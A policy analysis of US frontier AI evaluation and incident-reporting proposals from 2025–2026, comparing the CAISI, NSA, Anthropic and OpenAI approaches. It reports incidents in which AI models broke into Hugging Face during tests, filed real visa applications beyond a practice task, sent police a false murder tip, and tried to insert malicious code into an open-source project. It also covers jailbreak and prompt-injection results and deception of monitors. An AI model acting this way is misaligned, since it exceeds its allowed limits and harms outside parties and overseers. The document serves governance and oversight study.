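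CAISI also began testing foreign models, as Anthropic had asked. At the end of September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The gap is too large for the choice of test to explain easily, although the result suited an administration competing with China.

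By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and had published few of the results. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part through a task force CAISI convenes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

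### The June 2026 order

Four weeks later, the White House gave the leading role to other agencies. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Even the duty to consult the Commerce Department was added after the May draft, according to BGR's comparison of that draft with the signed order.

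The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. These partners are organizations that use early access to strengthen their defenses, and officials may help choose them. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets, including against disloyal government employees.

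The order's threshold covers only hacking, so the biologists' model could be capable of helping to cause an epidemic and still fall outside the definition if it was mediocre at hacking.

The order does not authorize compulsory licensing. As Just Security pointed out, the president could not have imposed it by order without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. A law that made testing compulsory would need an official way to identify dangerous models, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's benchmark could provide one.

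The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

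Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Its scope could be broader than hacking. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing models at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

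CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models it covers. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but much less reason to hide the rules on who gets tested and how long the review lasts. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting can't prepare for a review without knowing what would make it subject to one.

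Some critics argue that the program isn't voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, both concluded that companies now needed permission in practice. The events of June help explain why a company might hesitate to decline an invitation, but they don't show how the finished framework operates, because officials completed it only in August.

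### CAISI or the NSA

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Small updates wouldn't need a new evaluation unless they crossed a threshold.

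| Plan | Who leads the testing | Dangers covered | Must developers take part? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements of August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Capabilities and safety risks in general | No | The institute and the company, with some reports published |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | NIST, with security agencies consulted | National-security risks | Not yet | Mainly national-security agencies |
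| White House, June 2026 | NSA, with other agencies | Hacking ability, under the order itself | No | Classified, shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, with security agencies' help | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, recursive self-improvement | Yes, once CAISI is ready | The public, through the developer |

OpenAI argued for CAISI more than against the NSA, so its objections to the NSA are partly inferred. It wanted decisions about frontier AI to rest on transparency and public accountability, and a developer can't publish findings that an intelligence agency has classified. It also wanted a tester that could work openly with foreign safety institutes and write standards for private assessors. Finally, it was worried about much more than hacking. It called recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the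 coming decade, and the NSA's usual work has little to do with measuring how far AI has automated AI research.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Foreign customers might be wary of a model that an American spy agency had held for a month before its release. The NSA also looks for software flaws to use for espionage, so it might want to use a model that finds thousands of them as well as guard against it. A civilian agency that can only make recommendations is a more comfortable partner. CAISI was the weaker tester, but OpenAI asked Congress to strengthen it with a permanent legal basis, more money and freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. OpenAI also wanted CAISI's director to report to a Cabinet-level official.

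The case for the NSA is that it already has most of what CAISI would have to build. It employs some of the world's best hackers, who have clearances and secure computers. It knows which vulnerabilities foreign intelligence services are already using, so it can judge whether one found by a model is new. If a model due out in three weeks can break into power grids, the country needs a competent answer before then, and waiting for a civilian agency to recruit would be hard to justify.

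This argument is strong for hacking but weak for other risks. The NSA is no better placed than CAISI to judge a step in virology, and both would have to borrow experts. OpenAI's plan addresses this by having security agencies lend CAISI people and data immediately. The most sensible arrangement is probably for the NSA to run the hacking tests, the Energy Department to run the nuclear ones, and CAISI to coordinate them and deal with the companies. The task force CAISI convenes already works a little like this. But other agencies have to take the coordinator seriously, and CAISI was losing standing in 2026.

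### The deadline and CAISI's capacity

Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a provision-by-provision review of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

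CAISI's capacity is small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

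The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. More importantly, it has stopped publishing the agency's research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this will bring the agency more influence and money, while others fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Softened findings would badly weaken OpenAI's plan, which relies on publication to put pressure on developers.

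Even a much larger CAISI could miss deadlines. Suppose the limit is 30 days and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs 25 days per model. They can test about 29 models a year. Five developers that each release four models a year would submit only 20, but developers often release models in clusters because each wants to respond quickly to rivals' launches. If three models arrive on the same day, the third waits 25 days for a free team, and its results come on day 50, which is 20 days after its developer could have released it. A third team would solve the problem, but legislators don't like paying for staff who are idle for much of the year.

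Under the blueprint, developers would have no duty to submit models until CAISI is ready, and after that they could still release a model on time if CAISI fell behind. A Congress that wanted to avoid regulating the industry could therefore leave the law in place and not fund the agency. The institute adds that money alone wouldn't be enough, because experts haven't agreed on how to measure recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even biological and chemical capabilities.

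Some deadline is still reasonable, because without one an underfunded agency could hold up a safe product for months, and a hostile administration could delay a company it disliked without giving a reason. The Center for American Progress worried about such favoritism under the White House's secret framework, under which a president could restrict one company's model and allow a competitor's.

Congress could keep the deadline and remove its worst effects. The clock could start only when CAISI has full access to the model, so that a company gains nothing by cooperating slowly. Congress could also let the director extend the deadline once, with published reasons, when early results look alarming. Developers could pay for the testing, as drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 to help it hire enough reviewers to meet its deadlines. Fees would make CAISI less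 dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies it tests. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a simpler bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Providing the money would take a separate vote.

### Independent evaluators and the other developers

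Testing before public release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a company automating its own research might not release its best model for months. OpenAI therefore proposed that outside organizations certified by CAISI periodically examine the largest developers' powerful internal models, the security of their model weights, and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wanted a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety rules.

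Anthropic wanted to advance third-party testing in March 2025, and its June 2026 framework included outside review. The Institute for Security and Technology compares that framework to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, because a failed test could have legal consequences for a model's release. OpenAI's evaluators would inform the public and officials, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. If a test result can stop a product, it matters much more who picks and pays the evaluator, because a developer will prefer a lenient one.

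The institute doubts that private evaluators are the quickest solution. Certified assessors for this work barely exist, and there are only about five frontier developers to assess, so a government team could be both faster and more independent. That argument is persuasive if the government can hire the team, but otherwise private firms will do much of the work anyway. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company it partly owns is helping the government decide how to judge frontier models. That doesn't make the test bad, but it shows how hard it is to find evaluators with no stake in the result.

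The other developers' positions are harder to establish because they mostly signed agreements and argued little in public. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted testing by CAISI in May 2026. NIST's announcement didn't name Meta, but Meta attended the August meeting where companies agreed to the White House framework. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, which then included Google, Meta and Microsoft, supported voluntary government testing. This record shows that the companies will tolerate tests on agreed terms, but not whether they would choose CAISI or the NSA, or accept a legal duty to be tested.

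According to Axios, officials left open models, whose weights anyone can download, out of the framework and stated that nothing in it should restrict such models after release. This exemption may matter more to Meta than to the others, because Meta made its name in AI with open models. The exemption also covers developers who never signed an agreement, including foreign ones. Open releases are the hardest to undo, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

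## Which incidents did developers say should be reported, how fast and to whom?

Testers find only the dangers they look for, so governments also need to hear about incidents that have already happened. A reporting law has to specify which incidents count, how quickly companies must report them and to whom. Anthropic answered all three questions in June 2026. OpenAI mostly answered the first, and in September it added a duty to warn outsiders after a model breaks into their systems.

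### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted reported

Anthropic (2026) would oblige the largest developers to report every "critical safety incident" to a federal agency. The rule would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Four kinds of event count:

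- Someone copies a model's weights out of the company without permission, or maliciously alters them.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

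The list closely follows California's SB 53, but its clause on model weights is stricter. SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, which would exclude most thefts by spies. Anthropic recommended defining "catastrophic" in line with SB 53, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A government would learn about an attack that killed 50 people without a report, although the report might reveal that an AI model was involved. The clauses on stolen weights and deception are more useful in an emergency because both can apply before anyone gets hurt. But the deception clause has several conditions, and a company could dispute whether they were met. For example, the clause may not apply to a model that gets out of its test environment through a connection somebody left open, because the model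 hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

OpenAI wanted companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous model behavior and unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Parts of this are broader than Anthropic's list, because dangerous behavior needn't involve deception or an injury, and someone can access weights without taking them out of the company. In the invented case of the contractor whose account moved part of the weights to an unusual server, OpenAI's wording would already apply, but Anthropic's arguably wouldn't until the weights left the company.

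The words "deployed models" narrow the requirement considerably. On a literal reading, a company wouldn't have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights, even though the same list of requirements asks developers to protect unreleased weights. OpenAI may not have meant this, because the blueprint refers elsewhere to "internal deployments", so a model that the company's own engineers use every day might count as deployed. A model still being tested probably wouldn't count on either reading. The blueprint also sets no deadline for reports and doesn't specify who should receive them.

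Three months later, after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, Lehane proposed requiring developers to give "prompt written notice" to an outside organization when, during development or evaluation, a model gets around that organization's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had already advocated this in California. Lehane also supported federal requirements to report other serious incidents to the government, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents those should be.

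Anthropic's limit of 15 days from discovery matches the ordinary limit in California's SB 53. The law also requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and Anthropic's framework has no equivalent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several other rules with shorter limits. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

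Fifteen days is a reasonable time to determine whether a model deceived its developer, which may take careful work, but it is much too long to report stolen weights, because the thief could be running the model the same day. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit both cases.

Congress also wanted cyber incidents reported quickly. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA has written the detailed rule. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the rule was expected by the autumn. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. If an AI reporting law passed in 2027 took as long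 to implement, reports would not begin until after 2031.

The other frontier developers left less evidence of what they wanted. Google and Microsoft signed the European code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, which contains the time limits for incidents, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, so the signatures show only that these companies can accept deadlines of a few days. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed, but then proposed a longer deadline or none for the United States.

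### The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications

Two incidents from 2026 can be used to check what the definitions would cover. In one, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July while they were being tested. By the end of that month, OpenAI had publicly called this a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

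In the other incident, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department hadn't processed any of them. The department said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

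No regulator or court has applied the companies' proposals to these events, so the verdicts that follow are one reading of the wording.

Under Anthropic's four clauses, the Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case, which a cautious company would report but a reluctant one could plausibly argue it didn't have to. Nobody died, the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, and there is no public sign that anyone took OpenAI's weights, which leaves the clause on deception. The exemption for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. But officials would have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, as well as getting past its controls, and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

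OpenAI's June proposal probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's own break-in. The proposal was limited to deployed models, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the model at the center of the incident as an internal research model. Lehane's September wording, written after the break-in, does cover it. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face promptly and in writing, but it still wouldn't have had to tell the government.

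The visa applications fall outside all three texts. The model didn't steal anything or injure anyone, and it apparently didn't deceive Anthropic. Filing an incomplete form is hard to describe as dangerous behavior, and a form that anyone can submit isn't a protected system. Anthropic therefore told the government about something that its own proposed law wouldn't have required it to report. It deserves credit for that, but the case also shows how much the proposal relies on companies to report voluntarily. Officials would want to know that a model sent real documents to a live government service without anyone telling it to, because a model might later do the same with a service that controls something more important than visas.

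The two biologists' discovery wouldn't be an incident either, because nobody had stolen their unreleased model, misused it or lost control of it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's reporting rule would therefore require anyone to alert the government immediately. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would learn of the finding from the published risk reports due every six months, or from the document that accompanies a new release. Under OpenAI's, the finding would come out in CAISI's evaluation, if CAISI was ready.

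### Event, detection and report

A reporting deadline has little meaning unless the law specifies when the reporting period begins. In July 2026 an Anthropic model used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported that it left the name and contact fields blank.

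Hoefer said Anthropic detected the tip in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police criticized what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

If "late September" means the 21st to the 30th, the tip went unnoticed for 52 to 91 days, depending on when in July the model sent it. Anthropic then took 7 to 16 days to notify the police. Most of the total delay of 68 to 98 days therefore came before anyone noticed the tip. A 15-day limit that ran from detection would have allowed all or nearly all of Anthropic's delay, while a 72-hour limit would have required it to notify the police 4 to 13 days sooner.

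If reporting deadlines run from detection, a company that reads its test logs only once a quarter can meet every deadline, and closer monitoring gives a company more deadlines to meet. Under Anthropic's framework, the deadline also runs from when a developer discovers facts that would lead it to a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by ignoring evidence it has found, but it can still do so by leaving its logs unread. Running the deadline from the incident itself would be unfair, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

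It would be better to require monitoring as well as reporting. In September, Lehane proposed requiring developers to monitor for models that pursue their goals in ways people didn't intend, and he linked that duty to disclosure. This is probably the most useful part of OpenAI's September position, although he didn't suggest how quickly a company should be able to spot a problem. A simple addition would be to require every report to give the dates when the event happened, when the company detected it and when it notified anyone affected, so that officials could see which companies detect problems late.

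Members of Congress had already asked about detection. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had observed anomalous activity before 23 July. His office complained that Anthropic hadn't answered this question when members asked it on 10 August. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

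### What the government set up

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI in general.) Within a week it was responding to Anthropic's disclosures about government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a more active stance by the administration. The task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), developers also had to cooperate with law enforcement, and the requirement was "not optional".

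"Immediately" is faster than anything the developers had proposed. It is also hard to obey without a definition of which incidents count, because users get around some model's refusals every day and a company can't report each case to the White House. Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so the demand's force probably comes from other actions an administration can take against a company, such as the export controls it had applied to Anthropic's models in June.

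The task force held its first formal meeting in mid-October. It assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. He does not appear to have published a process by early December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, listed among the areas for future work sharing information about incidents and deciding which responsibilities belong to developers, to the firms that deploy models and to their users.

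A reporting duty that falls only on developers would miss an incident during outside testing unless the tester chose to tell the developer. On 4 August UK AISI, a government institute, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity tests. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic made the model, but UK AISI was running it and was best placed to notice the agents' behavior.

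*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by three government agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), has the most careful definitions. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

Its central term is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so compromises its operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An incident counts even if the agent affects nobody outside the company, and whether it happens during development, evaluation or use.

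NIST, NSA and CISA treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. The two can coincide, as they did at Hugging Face, where an attack on one company's systems was also a loss of control at another. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving a machine it shouldn't touch. When an attacker hijacks an agent, as CAISI's testers did with ChatGPT Agent, the agencies consider the agent to be following instructions, so they don't count its actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

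The visa applications probably qualify, because the operator had limited the task to a practice form and the agencies list unauthorized interactions with external parties among their examples. Hoefer reaches much the same conclusion. It is less clear whether the incident was "significant", since the 20 incomplete applications did no apparent harm. The agencies want organizations to score the severity of incidents, but they list developing severity scores as future work.

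When NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, it described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The document itself is broader and includes incidents that stay inside the company. A developer should follow the document, because the government should want to hear about an agent that defeats its controls even if it fails to reach the internet.

| Text | Who hears about an incident | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
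|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A federal agency, which shares the report with other agencies and national laboratories | Arguable, under the deception clause | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not specified | Probably not, because the model was not deployed | No |
| Lehane, September 2026 | The organization whose systems the model breached | Yes | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Federal officials | Yes | Yes |
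| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Affected parties, the government and the public, all voluntarily | Yes | Probably |

It makes some sense that the companies' texts were narrower than the agencies', because the companies were proposing binding law and the agencies' text binds nobody. Anthropic wanted fines for failing to report that would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. A vague definition is much more dangerous to a company when a mistake could cost it a share of its revenue. But a legislature could require reports of control incidents and reserve the large fines for companies that hide serious ones.

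Most of these texts do little for victims. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' practices leave them dangerously exposed. The practices do recommend that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents, but that helps only people who know which company to contact. The Philadelphia police, for example, had an anonymous tip and no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. Of the developers' proposals, only Lehane's rule would make a company tell a victim directly, and it wouldn't have helped the police because the model didn't break into anything.

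### Near misses

The agencies also define a control near miss as an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's proposals include reporting of near misses. Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended extending reporting rules to cover them.

The argument is partly statistical. Suppose a company surrounds its tests with three safeguards, each of which independently fails in 2% of runs. All three fail together in 8 runs per million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). Over 100,000 runs, the company should expect about 0.8 escapes, so it may well see none and conclude that its safeguards are working. It should also expect about 118 runs in which two safeguards fail and the third holds. If it counts 500 instead, the safeguards probably share a weakness, which the company can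 discover before anything escapes. Sharing that finding could help other developers with similar safeguards discover the weakness too.

The practical objection to reporting near misses is that there could be too many. Agents routinely run into blocked connections and denied permissions, and a developer running millions of tests could produce thousands of arguable near misses a week. CAISI has far too few people to read them. Companies could instead send regular counts by type of failure, with full reports only on the few that came closest to causing harm. That would require shared categories, which is another reason the unfinished work on severity matters.

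### Candid reports as evidence

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that other developers need this information to prevent the next incident, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want it too. Suppose an engineer warned in May that a test environment wasn't properly isolated, and a model escaped from it in July. The sentence about the May warning would be the most useful one in the report, but also the one the company's lawyer would most want to remove, because it suggests that the company knew about the danger and carried on.

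Neither company asked for general immunity in exchange for reporting. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" and wanted legal certainty for the narrower purpose of letting developers share what they learn from incidents with each other. Anthropic said complying with a federal law should not give developers immunity from state liability law, and it wanted penalties for misleading statements in required disclosures. It asked for an exemption from public-records laws, but that wouldn't protect a report from a court order. These positions are better than one might expect from companies facing lawsuits, but they still leave a company with a strong reason to file accurate, timely reports that contain almost no useful information.

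The European code includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note. This helps developers, but a plaintiff may still be able to use the facts in the report against them.

American aviation has gone further since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system works partly because NASA can't punish pilots. Under Anthropic's proposal, incident reports would go to an agency that could also seek fines, and the Super Intelligence Force demanded both disclosure and cooperation with law enforcement.

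The aviation model suits near misses better than break-ins. Letting a company escape a fine does little harm if its last safeguard stopped the agent, and everyone benefits from an honest account. But Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, and it would be unfair to keep it from learning what happened or seeking compensation. Under the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, courts can't admit the report itself as evidence, but plaintiffs can still seek the original logs and emails. An AI law could copy this compromise for serious cases and add Lehane's separate notice to the victim. Lawyers would then have less reason to cut damaging details from the report, because the email from May would be available to a court either way.

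OpenAI wanted to protect employees who report critical safety incidents to regulators. Anthropic also wanted anonymous internal reporting channels and a ban on contracts that stop staff from going to the authorities.

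## What did developers ask governments to build for responding to an AI emergency?

A government that receives a warning has to respond with the equipment, people and plans it already has. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for more of these. Anthropic published a long list of measures to fund, nearly all against biological and cyber attacks. OpenAI's list was shorter and much vaguer, but it included two ideas Anthropic hardly mentioned: computing capacity for the government to call on, and plans for containing a dangerous model already out in the world.

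### Anthropic's list

The second part of Anthropic's framework covers societal resilience, or defenses that reduce the harm from an attack wherever it comes from. Anthropic lists priorities for experts to develop, and concedes that biological and cyber defense were established fields long before frontier AI.

On biology, it recommends surveillance systems that can detect any unusual pathogen, because tests for known diseases could miss an engineered one. It also calls for stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, factories that can quickly make more, and cleaner air in hospitals, schools and transit hubs. Drug makers would keep the ingredients for new treatments in stock and have clinical-trial protocols ready. Forensic teams would be ready to travel to an outbreak and help identify who caused it. If the two biologists' model leaked, the most useful measure might be a rule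 requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying.

On cybersecurity, Anthropic wants the government to pay for engineers to work inside water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and other operators that can't defend themselves, and for security centers that several operators share. Operators would have to install software fixes on binding schedules, and a funded program would replace equipment too old to fix. The national cybersecurity agency would handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of vulnerability reports, each in under seven days. The main public catalogue of software flaws added about 40,000 entries in 2024, so on that measure the agency would handle between 400,000 and 4 million reports a year, a range too wide to budget for easily. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, is a start on this item.

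The framework gives no dollar amounts for any of this. It also mostly doesn't name agencies, which makes the list easier for other countries to use but leaves Congress to work out who would do what. Anthropic wants the replacement program modeled on earlier ones that removed equipment for national-security reasons, which gives some idea of the cost. It probably means the program to remove Chinese-made Huawei and ZTE equipment from small American telephone networks. Congress provided $1.9 billion for that in 2020, but the telephone companies turned out to need about $5 billion, and Congress didn't authorize the rest until December 2024.

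That delay and the history of the American respirator stockpile both support Anthropic's main argument that these defenses take years to build. The government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived and every country was trying to buy them at once. To address this kind of neglect, Anthropic proposes a compulsory review after any nationally significant biological incident, with public findings and legal deadlines for fixing what went wrong.

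But the argument applies to some government needs more than others. A government can name an official to take charge, or collect the big cloud companies' emergency phone numbers, in days and at almost no cost. Anthropic's list covers slow, expensive items well but quick, cheap ones like these poorly.

The framework is weakest on loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. It mentions two "promising directions": the capacity to detect and respond to such systems, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals published about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, says that this part of the agenda "needs much more work across the field".

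### OpenAI's list

OpenAI wanted the government to invest in AI-enabled defenses against biological and cyber attacks, in protecting critical infrastructure, and in "rapid response systems", which it didn't define.

OpenAI made its most specific request in April, in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it also calls its Cyber Action Plan. It proposed that the government lead in setting up a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share information about an attack and deploy urgent countermeasures. OpenAI also wanted officials to help decide which sectors and systems most needed help from its models. Most of the rest of the plan describes what OpenAI would do, chiefly give vetted defenders access to more capable and less restricted models. Many small hospitals and water utilities couldn't operate such models themselves, so OpenAI expected to reach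 them through security contractors and programs that CISA supports.

In October, OpenAI followed this with a blueprint on cyber defense. It wanted governments to require developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also listed "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among the old problems that governments and companies should now address.

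Google and Microsoft seem to have asked for much less in public. The closest they came was signing OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, along with Anthropic and many banks and security firms. Meta and SpaceXAI aren't among the signatories. According to CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, OpenAI's appeal included a request for more government funding and support for organizations that are short of resources. Like the Frontier Model Forum's joint reply in 2025, the letter is weak evidence of what any one signatory wanted.

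The more unusual of OpenAI's requests was for strategic computing capacity, which would let the United States "evaluate, govern, and deploy frontier AI systems when national security demands it". In an emergency, the government might suddenly need a lot of computing. For example, officials might want AI agents to search the systems of the country's roughly 3,000 electric utilities for the same intruder. If each search took eight chips a full day, the job would need 576,000 chip-hours, which would take 24 days with 1,000 chips or about two and a half days with 10,000.

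OpenAI didn't suggest how big this computing capacity should be or who should own it. The government could build its own data centers, which would also suit classified tests, but many of the chips would sit idle between emergencies. Or it could pay companies for the right to take over some of their chips in an emergency, much as U.S. airlines commit aircraft for the military to use in a crisis. The second option is probably cheaper, but it depends on companies giving up chips when their own customers also want them. The passage containing this request also called for public investment in computing and energy, and OpenAI would benefit from both.

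### What a containment playbook would contain

OpenAI first proposed "model-containment playbooks" in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. An accompanying newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, defines them in one line as coordinated response plans "to limit harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In June, the company asked only that agencies study whether such playbooks were feasible and what they would cost.

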